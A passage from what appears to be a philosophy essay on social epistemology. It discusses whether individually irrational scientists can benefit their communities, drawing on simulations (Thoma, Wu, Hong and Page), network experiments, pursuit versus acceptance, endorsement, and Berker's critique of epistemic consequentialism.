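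| | Ten scientists find both peaks (original) | Ten scientists find both peaks (corrected) | Valuable approaches that 100 scientists explore in 200 rounds (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% | 67% |
| Followers | 0% | 79% | 23% |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% | 37% |

In the corrected model, mavericks also no longer appeared to stimulate followers. A hundred followers explored 23% of the valuable approaches without mavericks, and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. On this landscape, scientists who worked as if they were alone also formed the best community, so the model gives the independence thesis no support.

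Alexander and colleagues do not deny that variety can help, but they argue that the value of learning from others depends on the shape of the landscape, which scientists rarely know. In a further simulation, an approach consisted of up to 96 elements, and whenever changing one element helped somebody, everyone else made the same change. When the elements interacted in a regular way, copying saved a great deal of time. In one such setting, groups needed about 280 steps, compared with nearly 1,000 for people working alone. When the interactions followed no pattern, copying made almost no difference to the final result, because a change that improves one person's approach can worsen another's.

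### Explorers who need extractors

Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, objected to the follower rule itself. Followers spend much of their time repeating what others have done, although only the first use of an approach counts as progress in the model. Real scientists can read the earlier results instead. Thoma remarks that the economist John Hicks followed Keynes's lead after reading the *General Theory* but did not write the book again.

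Thoma replaced followers with "extractors", who choose an untried approach close to the best discovery they know of. Her "explorers" choose approaches as far as possible from other people's work. She concluded that mixing the two is beneficial unless scientists are too inflexible in choosing new topics or too ignorant of work that differs from their own.

An earlier draft, *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (2013), gives figures for groups of 40 scientists. When scientists could see and reach only adjacent approaches, all-explorer groups had found 67% of the landscape's total value after 150 rounds, equal mixtures 60%, and all-extractor groups 30%. Extractors gain little from an explorer's discovery if they never hear of it or cannot reach it. When scientists could see and move two steps away, the best group after 300 rounds contained 30% explorers and had found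 98% of the value. With a range of three steps or more, some mixture was ahead of both uniform groups at every stage Thoma recorded.

In the mixed groups, explorers personally found less of value than extractors did. A scientist who wants to make as many valuable discoveries as she can should therefore be an extractor, but a community of only extractors does badly. This result is better evidence for the first half of the independence thesis than the original contrast between mavericks and followers, though this norm, too, is about which work to choose.

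### Copying something better instead of the best

A group can preserve variety even if none of its members seeks novelty. In *Better than Best*, the philosopher Jingyi Wu (2023) simulated scientists who each copy a randomly chosen colleague whose result is better than their own, though not necessarily the best.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara follow this rule. Ben can copy only Ana, since Cara's result is worse than his. Cara can copy either of them, and half the time she picks Ben's approach just as Ben switches to Ana's, so she is the only one on the higher hill. The table shows the worth of her approach in each round if the three work separately in rounds 2 and 3 and compare results again in round 4.

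| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara copies Ana | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cara copies Ben | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

By round 4, Cara has overtaken the others, so they copy her, and by round 6 all three have reached the higher peak. In each of the first two rounds, her choice gave her one point less than she could have scored, but she still improved on her previous result because she only copies solutions better than her own. For Wu, the rule's practical attraction is that it never makes anyone worse off from one round to the next, whereas a scientist who tries an unpromising option to gain information may have to accept a worse result.

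Wu simulated communities of 100 scientists. As in Michelini and Osorio's simulation, each approach was a set of linked choices, but there were 20 choices instead of ten, which makes more than a million possible approaches. In some rounds the scientists copied, and in the rest they tried changing one choice. Communities that copied the best approach were ahead at first and agreed sooner. Communities whose members copied an approach that was better than their own, but not necessarily the best, explored several hills before they agreed. They ended up with better approaches in every setting where scientists worked on their own for at least one round between rounds of copying.

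The advantage was less reliable when they copied in every round. In the example, Cara's approach is worth 4 after round 1, while Ana's is worth 6 and Ben's 5. If Cara had to copy again immediately, she would leave the higher hill before she had climbed it.

In Wu's simulations, adding links made communities that copied the best solution found so far much less successful, but did little harm to the others. The rule those other communities followed could therefore provide the benefit that Zollman obtained from sparse networks without keeping results from anybody.

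Individuals are still tempted to copy the best solution. Wu also simulated communities in which 40% of the members copied a solution better than their own and the rest copied the best one. Everyone eventually settled on the same solution, but those who copied the best had better results along the way. They benefited from the others' exploration without contributing to it. In a community of 100, one person's choice is unlikely to decide which solution the group settles on, so she does better by copying the best.

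Wu presents the result as a demonstration of the independence thesis, and it is one if the individual norm is "use the best approach you know of". The simulated scientists know exactly how good each approach currently is, so Cara can adopt Ben's approach while correctly believing that Ana's is better today. Her choice breaks a rule about what to pursue, at a small loss, without breaking any rule about what to believe.

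An AI system that gives all scientists the same advice can have a similar effect to a leader whom everyone copies. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin 2026) simulates 100 scientists who face 20 linked choices and can consult an AI system about ten of them. The system recommends whatever the most successful scientist is doing on those ten. This reduced the variety of approaches by about 25% on average. It improved the final result mainly when the ten choices were almost independent of the other ten and scientists did not consult the system too often. Otherwise it was often useless or harmful. Advice tailored to each scientist's other choices helped in more conditions, but the simulation assumed that the system knew exactly what every change would achieve. In a study of 41.3 million papers, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026) found that scientists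 who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by about 5%. Some of the individual advantage may arise because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner.

### Able groups and diverse groups

All the members of Wu's most successful communities follow the same rule, but variety can also come from people who search in different ways. Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a group of diverse problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones.

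In their simulation, 2,000 positions lie in a circle and each has a random value. Every searcher has three step lengths. From position 40, someone with steps of 2, 5 and 11 checks positions 42, 45 and 51, and moves if she finds a higher value. If she doesn't, she is stuck, and a teammate takes over from position 40. A teammate with steps of 2, 5 and 12 can check only one new position, 52, whereas one with steps of 3, 7 and 8 can check three. The searchers who did best alone tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. A team of ten searchers picked at random usually reached a higher value than a team of the ten best.

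Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It assumes that there is a limited number of types of searcher, that one type is better than all the others but sometimes gets stuck, and that some type can always improve on a solution that is not yet the best. Now take the ten best searchers from an enormous pool. All ten will belong to the best type. If that type succeeds from 70% of starting positions, ten copies of it also succeed from 70%. A random group that is large enough will almost certainly include every type, so it always succeeds. (The theorem compares groups of equal size, but a thousand copies of the best type do no better than ten.)

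The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is trivial once you see how the proof works. She also argued that the simulated groups succeed because their members are picked at random, not because they are diverse. She is right about the theorem, which compares a group of clones with a group that contains everybody. Her argument about the simulation is weaker. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that random selection helps there because it produces a diverse group.

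Patrick Grim and colleagues found a more serious limitation in the same year. When the values around the circle are completely random, a searcher who does well on one circle has no skill that she can use on the next. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby positions had similar values and a good search method could work on more than one problem. Groups of the best searchers could then beat random groups. In most fields, an expert's record presumably reflects some skill that carries over to new problems, so the original simulation doesn't justify choosing experts, such as surgeons, at random.

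The simulation does show that selecting people by individual performance can produce a group whose members duplicate one another, much as Daoust's jury became less accurate when it replaced its unreliable members. It supports the first half of the independence thesis better than the second, because someone who searches in an unusual way isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

### Experiments with people

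Unlike simulated scientists, who copy by a fixed rule, real people decide for themselves when to copy and when to explore. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had participants guess numbers between 0 and 100 over 15 rounds. A hidden curve determined how many points each guess earned, and participants also saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. In one experiment, members of a group tended to converge on similar guesses even though a different guess would have been just as good.

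The best network depended on the problem. According to Newswise, groups in which everyone saw everyone else's guesses did best on simple problems. On harder ones, "small world" groups did better. Their members mainly saw the guesses of the people on either side, but a few distant links brought in good ideas from elsewhere. Fast copying does no harm when the curve has a single peak, because there is no lower peak where the group could get stuck, but when there are several peaks, a group benefits if parts of it keep searching in different places.

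Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, got a different result from 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 players searched a map for oil. Groups did better when news could spread quickly, even though the map had a high peak that was hard to find, which should have favoured slower networks.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, found that groups benefited from having fewer links between members. Groups of six combined ingredients into remedies for an imaginary disease. Remedies could be improved along two separate lines, and the most advanced ones required products from both. When all six members could see one another's work, they tended to pursue the same line. Partially connected groups were more likely to develop both lines and then combine them.

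These findings conflict less than they seem to. Every player in the oil game had three neighbours in every network, so Mason and Watts varied how many steps information took to cross the group, not how many others each player could see. Their result therefore does not show that players would have done even better if they had seen all 15 of the others.

The tasks also rewarded different things. Someone who hears of a rich oil field can use it immediately, so hearing of it later earns fewer points. In the remedy game, a group later needs both lines of development, and fast copying makes it more likely to drop one.

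People's willingness to explore also matters, as it did in Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulations. Mason and Watts attributed their result to players' choices between exploring and copying, which the network influenced. None of the three experiments told people how to copy, so they do not test whether real groups would benefit from Wu's rule.

### When success is only apparent

The searchers in these models and experiments can see at least roughly how good a solution is, whereas scientists can see only how well a theory fits the data they have. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated communities of 20 to 200 scientists with this limitation. Each scientist runs experiments and trains a small neural network, which serves as her theory, to predict the results. The theory's perceived success is its fit to the data already collected, and its actual success is its fit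 to fresh data from the system under study.

In 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings, theories generally seemed better than they were, and the gap grew with the number of variables the scientists had to consider. The gap existed even when nobody copied. One cause is overfitting. A curve with ten adjustable parameters can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements and still predict the eleventh badly, because it fits the noise as well as the pattern.

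Scientists in the model can replace parts of their theories with parts of a colleague's. Louis and Dubova varied the strength of success bias, their term for the scientists' preference for colleagues whose theories seem successful. The gap between perceived and actual success was larger when this bias was strong.

| Measure of success | Correlation with success bias |
|---|---|
| Perceived success, average theory | +0.17 |
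| Actual success, average theory | −0.05 |
| Actual success, best quarter of theories | −0.57 |
| Actual success, worst quarter of theories | +0.36 |

Scientists with poor theories gained by copying, but the community's theories became more alike, and fewer excellent ones emerged. The average quality of theories barely changed. Whether success bias is bad therefore depends on the group's epistemic goal. It does harm if one outstanding theory is worth more than many adequate ones, as may be true in basic physics. If the priority is that nobody relies on a very poor theory, as it might be among doctors who each treat their own patients, success bias helps.

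Louis and Dubova then had a computer program search for the settings that made theories seem most successful. It chose a strong success bias. Compared with settings picked at random, its final choices ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only at the 32nd for actual success. This gap is not due to copying alone, because the program could also choose how flexible the theories were, and it always chose the maximum, which encourages overfitting.

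The simulated communities do badly partly because their members evaluate theories badly, so their failure is not evidence that good individual conduct can fail a group. The members adopt whichever theory best fits the available data. This looks like following the evidence, which is why the results might seem to count against a norm of belief as well as a rule about what to work on. But a careful reasoner gives a flexible theory less credit for fitting old data, because it can do so too easily. She can also test a colleague's theory on new data before adopting it, which the simulated scientists never do.

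## Whether the individuals who help the group are irrational

A similar objection applies to the second half of the independence thesis. A member who helps the group by departing from the usual rules may not have broken any epistemic norm. The sixth doctor in the opening case kept prescribing Treatment B because she was fond of it, which is a bad reason. Another doctor could have done the same for a good reason, and the other five would have learned just as much from her.

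### Working on a theory without believing it

Suppose a doctor has seen Treatment B cure four of ten patients, and her credence that it cures 60% of patients rather than 40% has fallen to 0.4. She now expects B to cure 48% of patients (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40%), compared with 50% for Treatment A. If she tries B on 50 more patients, she can expect one fewer cure on average than if she gave them A. But the trial will help the doctors choose between the treatments. For every thousand patients they treat afterwards, she can expect about 33 extra cures, even allowing for the chance of a misleading result. She can therefore run the trial while believing, as her evidence suggests, that B is probably worse.

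Philosophers of science distinguish in such cases between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, applies the distinction to Copernicus. He argues that the evidence in the sixteenth century did not justify accepting that the Earth goes round the Sun, and that people who accepted it were unreasonable even though later astronomers proved them right. But it was rational to work on the theory. Pursuit has a weaker standard, so scientists can develop new ideas without lowering the standard for acceptance. Laudan applies the standard for acceptance strictly, and holds that someone who accepted Lysenko's biology to advance her career in Stalin's Soviet Union had no good reason to think it correct.

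According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, Laudan also proposed a rule for each attitude. Scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is now solving them fastest. If an old tradition has solved forty problems but only one in the last decade, and a new one has solved five, all in that decade, they should accept the old one and pursue the new one. One objection in the entry is that people may count problems differently. For example, the motions of the planets could count as one problem or eight.

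Another drawback is that if everyone in a community follows the rule, they will all work on the same tradition, the one that is solving problems fastest, just as Kitcher's chemists all followed the better-supported theory. The rule also gives the five doctors no reason to return to B, whose recent record is poor. A good rule of pursuit must therefore not only separate pursuit from acceptance but also allow colleagues to make different choices.

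In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) treat pursuing a theory as an investment: scientists weigh what they might learn against the time and money required. Two rival theories can both be good investments, although they cannot both be the best account of the facts. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn a great deal from the search whether or not the particle existed, so even a physicist who doubted its existence had a reason to look for it.

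### Endorsement

Scientists often defend the theories they work on, and defending a theory looks more like believing it than working on it does. Fleisher (2018), in *Rational Endorsement*, describes an imaginary entomologist, Ellie, who studies a brightly coloured moth from Madagascar. Most of her colleagues think that the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous. Ellie thinks this is the more likely explanation, but she works on the theory that the moths use their colours to signal to one another, because few others are working on it. She defends the signalling theory in print and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

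Fleisher calls this researcher's attitude endorsement. Someone who endorses a theory plans her research around it, reasons from it within her field, feels obliged to defend it and does not drop it at the first serious objection. She cannot endorse a theory she knows is false, but she can endorse one she thinks is probably false, which it would be irrational to believe. The aim of endorsement is to help inquiry go well, whereas the aim of belief is the truth of the particular claim.

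Ellie chooses the signalling theory because too few people are working on it. Her reason bears on how the community can find the truth, though it does not make the theory more likely to be true. Fleisher calls such considerations extrinsic epistemic reasons, and has to explain why they are not just practical ones. Suppose endorsing a theory meant working near a good sandwich shop, and well-fed scientists think better. The sandwiches would promote inquiry, but they would hardly be an epistemic reason to endorse the theory.

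Fleisher answers that an epistemic reason must promote inquiry in a way that the field's standards allow. Similarly, a chess player might win by moving a rook so that her opponent sees an intimidating tattoo on her arm, but the tattoo is not a chess reason for the move. Fleisher leaves open whether a field's standards come from convention or from the nature of its subject. If they are conventions, whether Ellie's reason counts as epistemic depends partly on what entomologists agree on. Either way, she has not believed anything against her evidence.

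### Whether research needs believers

People might find it hard to spend years on a theory they think is probably false. If so, a community would need some members who believe more than their evidence supports. In a later paper, *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher argues that endorsement can be more resilient than belief, and that it is sincere because it does not deceive anyone. This helps to show that Ellie can rationally carry on after bad results, but not that she will have the energy to. Lawyers work hard for clients whose innocence they doubt, but a trial is shorter than most research programmes, and lawyers get paid even if they lose. Simulations can't show whether research needs believers, because simulated scientists never become discouraged, so any evidence that it does will have to come from psychology.

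Mayo-Wilson and colleagues raise a different difficulty. They think a scientist's commitment to a theory ought to show in what she does, and they ask what it could mean to believe a theory that one uses no more often than its rivals. Part of the disagreement is about words. *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates* points out that "accept" can mean believing a theory, using it provisionally or working on it. But Ellie's beliefs do show in her actions, for example when she tells people outside her field what she really thinks.

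The preferred-action learners of Theorem 2 also act much as their evidence suggests. When a learner's favourite has the poorer record, she tries it with probability 1% in round 100 and 0.1% in round 1,000. She behaves like someone who accepts that another option is probably better but occasionally checks. Requiring action to follow belief eventually rules out testing every discarded theory forever, but it allows another trial of B this year.

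### Which models need unjustified beliefs

If scientists can explore a method without believing it is better, several of the simulations are much weaker evidence about belief. Zollman's stubborn scientists help their community because, in his model, scientists use only the method they think is better, so only a strong opinion can keep them testing a method after bad luck. A scientist who took every result seriously but reserved some trials for the method that looked worse could help in the same way. Similarly, bias helps the community of Gabriel and O'Connor's scientists, who reject many of their colleagues' reports, but only in comparison with a community of unbiased scientists who never explore.

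Theorem 2 is unaffected, since it concerns methods of choosing actions. For the same reason, it provides no example of a helpful irrational belief.

A community can also sustain two theories even when nobody starts out committed to either. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin 2026) simulates agents who consider both the phlogiston and oxygen theories and initially give them equal weight. Eight agents observed how much gas a burning substance took up, and eight observed how its mass changed. When they shared what each theory led them to expect, but not how strongly they favoured it, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they shared their weights as well, both groups favoured oxygen. However, these agents receive observations whatever they think, so the simulation does not show whether uncommitted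 people would keep running the experiments.

Daoust's jury is harder to explain away, because a jury has nothing to explore. Melania's odd method made her wrong more often than right, yet the majority was right more often when she used it than when she used her improved method. She could in principle form her beliefs by the improved method and vote by the old one, but she would have a reason to do so only if she knew that the old method was right whenever William and Harry disagreed. Without that knowledge, she helps the jury by judging badly, and nothing in her situation makes her judgement reasonable.

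### Why a helpful error needs explaining

Rich and Liu also doubt that individuals who help the group are irrational, but they argue from how social scientists explain behaviour. Social scientists normally start by asking how a person's conduct might be rational in some sense. If one explanation fails, they try another before concluding that the person made a mistake. They don't assume that groups are rational, so a bad group made up of good individuals needs no special explanation. But when many people seem to make the same error and their group benefits, social scientists have to explain both why people keep making it and why it helps.

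Rich and Liu compare this with research on why people cooperate. Most people don't steal from one another even when they could get away with it. One explanation is that people evolved to help their relatives and mistakenly treat strangers the same way, but then human society would depend on constant mistakes. Another is that cooperative groups do better than uncooperative ones, but this doesn't explain why selfish people don't take over within each group. More satisfactory explanations identify how the cooperative person benefits. She may meet the same people again, others may hear how she behaved, or cooperative people may prefer to deal with one another.

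The same reasons could explain why some people refuse to join an information cascade. Stock traders face the temptation to follow the crowd every working day, so a trader may resist it if she expects others to copy her. Reputation may matter more among strangers. Many people are proud of thinking for themselves, and some shopping websites reward helpful reviewers with vouchers. Rich and Liu acknowledge the limits of these explanations. In a large group, someone who stops cooperating to punish one person may punish everybody. On a large website, a customer who reviews a cookbook independently can do little to encourage equally independent reviews of the products she will want next.

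Rich and Liu are troubled by the coincidence of individual errors helping groups, but it is smaller than it looks. Someone who trusts her own evidence too much will sometimes break a cascade and so reveal evidence that the others lack. She need not intend this, because the benefit follows from the rules of the game. The same error does harm in other settings, such as when Zollman's most stubborn scientists are connected in a ring. The second half of the thesis does not claim that all sorts of errors help groups in most situations, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

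Rich and Liu's approach is also difficult to refute. They do not deny that people are sometimes irrational, but they say of rational explanations for individual behaviour, "seek and ye shall find". Such an explanation is worth little unless it makes predictions that could turn out false. In the urn game, only later players benefit when somebody breaks a cascade. If people break cascades to cooperate, they should do so less often when they are last in line, when the group will never meet again or when nobody will know who made which guess. If they go by their own ball just as often in these conditions, cooperation is not the reason. An experimenter could also pay each player for a second guess that nobody else sees. A cooperative player would use it to name the urn her total evidence supports, but one who overrates her own ball would repeat her first guess.

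The evidence so far is mixed. Hung and Plott's players broke cascades more often when they earned money for a correct majority, which fits Rich and Liu's view. But people generally give their private information too much weight, which suggests that some of them are mistaken.

Even a successful explanation of why these individuals are rational may concern the wrong norm. Rich and Liu define rationality as maximizing utility, broadly construed. A reviewer who contradicts the crowd to earn a voucher may be rational in this sense, but the voucher is no evidence that she is right. If she writes something she does not believe, she breaks no norm of belief. But if her wish for a reputation leads her to believe it, her belief is as poorly supported as it would have been without the reward. As a defence of confirmation bias, Mercier and Sperber's theory has the same limitation, since it explains how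 the bias is useful but does not show that it gives people better grounds for their opinions.

### A norm for people who have colleagues

One can also defend the helpful individual by arguing that philosophers have judged her by the wrong rule. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues discuss methods that would be "fundamentally irrational for a scientist learning in isolation", but few scientists learn in isolation. A doctor who favours B and knows that a colleague favours A does not need a method designed for someone who must test both treatments alone.

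Suppose the norm is instead to use a method that will lead you to the best option in the group you actually belong to. The preferred-action learners satisfy this norm when every treatment has an advocate. The learners of Theorem 1 violate it, because they stop experimenting too soon when they can see each other's results. Neither theorem then shows a conflict between individual and group, because the group succeeds exactly when each of its members does. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues could accept this, since they are criticizing philosophers who assume that a good method for one person must be good for a community.

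Fleisher builds colleagues into the norm in another way. Fleisher's ideal inquirer places extra value on work that would add more to a programme's chance of success, so she may choose a less probable theory. Kitcher had dismissed a similar idea as a redefinition of rationality. Fleisher replies that the point is to explain systematically why researchers like Ellie are behaving well, not to stipulate a new meaning.

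The reply is persuasive about Ellie, whose conduct seems sensible before anyone defines "rational". But if "rational" comes to mean "does what is best for the community", that definition makes the first half of the thesis almost impossible. The conflict Kitcher described remains under another name, because a person may know everything about her colleagues without sharing their goals.

For example, suppose each of the five doctors has 20 patients left to treat before a new drug replaces both A and B. Each doctor has a credence of 0.4 that B is better and cares only about her own patients. She can give her first ten patients either A or B. The doctors then pool their results, and each gives her last ten patients whichever treatment looks better. The table compares a doctor's expected number of cures with the number she would expect if nobody tried B.

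| | The other four try B | Nobody else tries B |
|---|---|---|
| **She tries B** | 0.13 more | 0.05 fewer |
| **She uses A** | 0.30 more | no difference |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, although the numbers are small because each doctor has so few patients. Each does better by leaving the trial to the others, so nobody runs it, although all five would gain if everyone did. None of them has misread the evidence or misunderstood her colleagues. Telling them to take into account that they are part of a group changes nothing unless it also means caring about one another's patients, which sounds more like a moral norm than an epistemic one.

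The argument also doesn't help with norms of belief. The rule to follow one's total evidence already requires people to take their colleagues' reports into account, and D was following that rule when Zollman's fully connected group of four abandoned the better treatment.

### Which norms the helpful individuals break

Norms of belief concern how confident to be in a claim, norms of inquiry concern what to investigate and how, and norms of practical reason concern what best serves a person's goals. Philosophers disagree about whether norms of inquiry are epistemic at all. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, David Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* challenges the common assumption that epistemic norms govern inquiry as they govern belief. If Thorstad is right, the second half of the thesis can rely only on cases where somebody breaks a norm of belief. There are fewer of these,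 and in several the group could get the same benefit from someone whose beliefs fit her evidence.

| What the helpful person does | Norm she seems to break | Kind of norm |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps testing an option with a poor record | Use the option that looks best | Inquiry or practical reason; also belief if she thinks the option is best |
| Starts with a very strong opinion | Be no more confident than your evidence allows | Belief, although she updates correctly |
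| Rejects unwelcome results | Take account of all your evidence | Belief |
| Does not see some colleagues' results | Seek out the evidence that exists | Inquiry if she could have seen them; otherwise none |
| Runs a risky trial from which others will learn | Do what best serves your own goals | Practical reason |
| Goes against an information cascade | Announce what your total evidence supports | Practical reason if she only announces it; belief if she overrates her own evidence |
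| Judges by an unreliable method that happens to complement the other jurors' | Judge by the most reliable method you can | Belief |
| Argues only for her own side | Weigh both sides fairly | Inquiry; also belief if she convinces herself |
| Joins a less promising research programme, for credit or to be useful | Use the method most likely to succeed | Inquiry |
| Copies a good solution instead of the best one | Use the best approach you know of | Inquiry |

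## Whether benefit to the group can justify a norm of belief

A few of the people who help their groups do break a norm of belief, and then the conflict is real. Suppose that Nora's evidence supports a credence of only 0.3 in a theory. Only she has the skills to develop it, but she cannot spend years working on it unless she believes it. If she came to believe it, each of her fifty colleagues would have a 90% chance of ending up with the right view of the theory, instead of 80%. On average, they would have five more true beliefs among them. Nora's own chance of being right would fall from 70% to 30%. Does the benefit to her colleagues justify her in believing the theory?

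### Judging beliefs by their results

Benefit to the group could justify a norm of belief under epistemic consequentialism, which justifies beliefs by the epistemic good they promote. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* entry, such a theory states what is valuable for its own sake, ranks beliefs or ways of forming them by how well they promote it, and uses the ranking to settle which beliefs are justified. Most consequentialists start from veritism, the claim that only true belief is good in itself and only false belief is bad. They need both halves, as William James explained, because someone who cared only about having true beliefs could believe everything, and someone who cared only about avoiding false ones could believe nothing.

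The best-known theory of this kind is Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields a high enough share of true beliefs, so eyesight in good light passes and wishful thinking fails. In 1999 Goldman extended the approach to society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judges social practices by how reliably they produce true beliefs. This test can be applied to a secret ballot or the priority rule, and someone might also apply it to Nora's belief and conclude that she should hold it.

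That conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first is that everybody's true beliefs count. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, notes that most veritists count only the believer's own. The second is that a belief's later effects count toward its justification. Some consequentialists reject this assumption, including Isaac Levi, whose theory of which hypotheses scientists should accept ignores the later effects of accepting them. Unless both assumptions hold, the five extra true beliefs among Nora's colleagues do nothing to justify hers. A consequentialist about belief can therefore deny that benefit to a group justifies a belief.

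### One falsehood for many truths

The main objection to consequentialism comes from a case devised by Roderick Firth. In the version Berker uses, a scientist has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that he does not. A religious organisation will fund her research only if she believes in God, and she is too bad a liar to pretend. The money would let her replace many false beliefs with true ones. If she made herself believe in God for this reason, she would gain far more true beliefs than she lost, yet her belief in God would be unjustified.

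Berker draws the general lesson that whether a belief is justified has nothing to do with its effect on the truth of one's other beliefs. He calls this the separateness of propositions, echoing the complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons when it permits a doctor to kill one healthy patient and save five with the organs. Berker allows that some sacrifices of one person for others may be right in ethics, but he thinks no such trade-off is ever acceptable in evaluating individual beliefs.

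Unlike in Firth's case, the true beliefs Nora would promote are other people's and concern the same theory she would be wrong about. Neither difference seems to help justify her belief. If a colleague asked why she believed the theory, she could only reply that the field needed her to, which is no evidence that the theory is true. Berker also rules out appeals to later true beliefs about the same proposition. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* treats such appeals as a separate problem for consequentialists, because a belief can seem unjustified even when holding it promotes the epistemic good with respect to its own subject.

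Consequentialists can reply that only a belief's immediate contribution counts, not what it causes later, which makes the grant irrelevant. Berker objects that nothing in consequentialism explains this restriction, and that the restriction still allows some bad trade-offs. Suppose someone knows that exactly one of three equally plausible claims is false, but cannot tell which. If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −1, believing all three scores 2 − 1 = 1, while suspending judgement scores 0. Yet she ought to suspend judgement. A larger penalty for false beliefs only means that the example needs more claims. If a false belief is worth −3, believing five claims of which one is false still scores 4 − 3 = 1.

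Even if this reply works against Firth's case, it does not help defend Nora's belief. Her belief would benefit her colleagues only through its later effects, so it is no more defensible on a theory that excludes those effects than it is on Berker's view.

Reliabilists have another answer, because they assess the process that produces a belief instead of the belief itself. Berker responds with the case of someone who believes that every number she considers is not prime. She is right about 75% of the numbers up to 100 and 92% of those up to a million, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. Her process is extremely reliable, but her belief that 7 is not prime is hardly justified. A reliabilist could describe the process more narrowly, as one for judging numbers up to ten, where it is right only 60% of the time. Berker answers that he could construct a similar case however the process is described.

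Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2014), in *A defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, defend reliabilism against Berker's arguments. Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism*, attacks the metaphor behind those arguments. He argues that if propositions are separate in the way people are, that does not support a ban on trade-offs between them, and if they are separate in some other way, nobody has explained how. This criticism of the metaphor is fair, because a patient who dies for five others loses her own life, whereas a proposition loses nothing when somebody is wrong about it. But the verdict on Firth's scientist rests, rather than on the metaphor, on the plainer observation that a grant is not evidence about God.

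### A good rule and a justified belief

People can judge rules, institutions and character traits by their results. A research council might hire a stubborn scientist because her field has dropped a good theory too soon. If she helps the field find the truth, hiring her was a good decision. Her overconfident belief in the theory may still be unjustified, because that depends on what her evidence supports and not on whether the belief helps the field.

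Whether a rule is beneficial must be judged separately from whether a belief it permits is justified. If a belief were justified whenever a beneficial rule permitted it, the problem of the prime numbers would arise again. A rule requiring every scientist to overrate her favourite theory might lead a field to more truths, but it would not give any scientist better grounds for her opinion.

Berker's alternative is to assess beliefs without reference to goals. He mentions evidentialism, on which a belief is justified if and only if the believer's evidence supports it on balance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a drawback of this approach. A veritist can say that people should respect evidence because doing so tends to make their beliefs accurate, but someone who rejects that explanation may have to treat the norm as a basic fact.

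Levy and Alfano, in *Knowledge From Vice*, defend a double verdict of this kind on traditional knowledge. The Tukanoan people of South America make cassava safe to eat by scraping, grating and washing the roots, boiling the liquid, and letting the rest stand for two days before baking it. Cassava poisoning takes a long time to appear and affects only some people, so a cook who looked for a reason behind every step would probably find some of them pointless. When traders took the plant to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the method, people ate it badly prepared, and chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem in some areas. Levy and Alfano argue that communities preserve such knowledge through dispositions that look more like vices than virtues, such as unquestioning imitation. They decline to call these dispositions virtues, because the imitator does not deserve credit for what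 she knows.

The cook may be more reasonable than this suggests. If her elders have eaten cassava all their lives and stayed healthy, she has good evidence for copying them exactly, even if she cannot say what each step does. But the double verdict is sound, and anyone who accepts Berker's objection can accept it too.

### Why people call one another irrational

Norms of belief could also serve the community less directly. Perhaps people have such norms, and criticise those who break them, because a community whose members follow them learns more. Sinan Dogramaci proposed in 2012 that calling a belief irrational pressures others to adopt the speaker's own rules for forming beliefs. If everyone does this, the community moves towards a shared set of rules.

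Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, ask what people gain from criticising beliefs as irrational. The gain cannot just be consistency, since people also criticise conspiracy theorists whose stories fit together perfectly. Nor can it just be reliability. Philosophers often discuss an imaginary clairvoyant whose visions are nearly always right, though he has no evidence that they are, and most people would call his beliefs irrational.

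They answer that shared, reliable rules let people serve as one another's "epistemic surrogates". If you follow the same rules as I do, you will draw the conclusion from your evidence that I would have drawn. I can then take your word without checking your record or asking for your evidence, and each of us can investigate different things. The clairvoyant's word is useless to people who have not first tested him, and in the time that takes they could often have settled the question themselves.

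The argument requires uniqueness, the thesis that a given body of evidence supports only one rational view. Permissivists reject it and think two people with the same evidence can disagree and both be rational. Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, argue that permissivism would make the word "rational" much less useful. They hold that someone who calls another person's belief rational is committed to adopting it, unless she has relevant evidence that the other person lacks. If two experts rationally hold credences of 0.4 and 0.7 on the same evidence, nobody can adopt both.

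Without shared standards, the same reported credence can reflect substantial evidence or none. For example, a doctor with no evidence of her own might have a credence of 0.5 in Treatment B when a colleague reports a credence of 0.8. If the colleague also started at 0.5, the colleague's evidence favours B by 4 to 1, and the doctor should move to 0.8. If the colleague started at 0.8, the colleague has no evidence for B, and the doctor should stay at 0.5.

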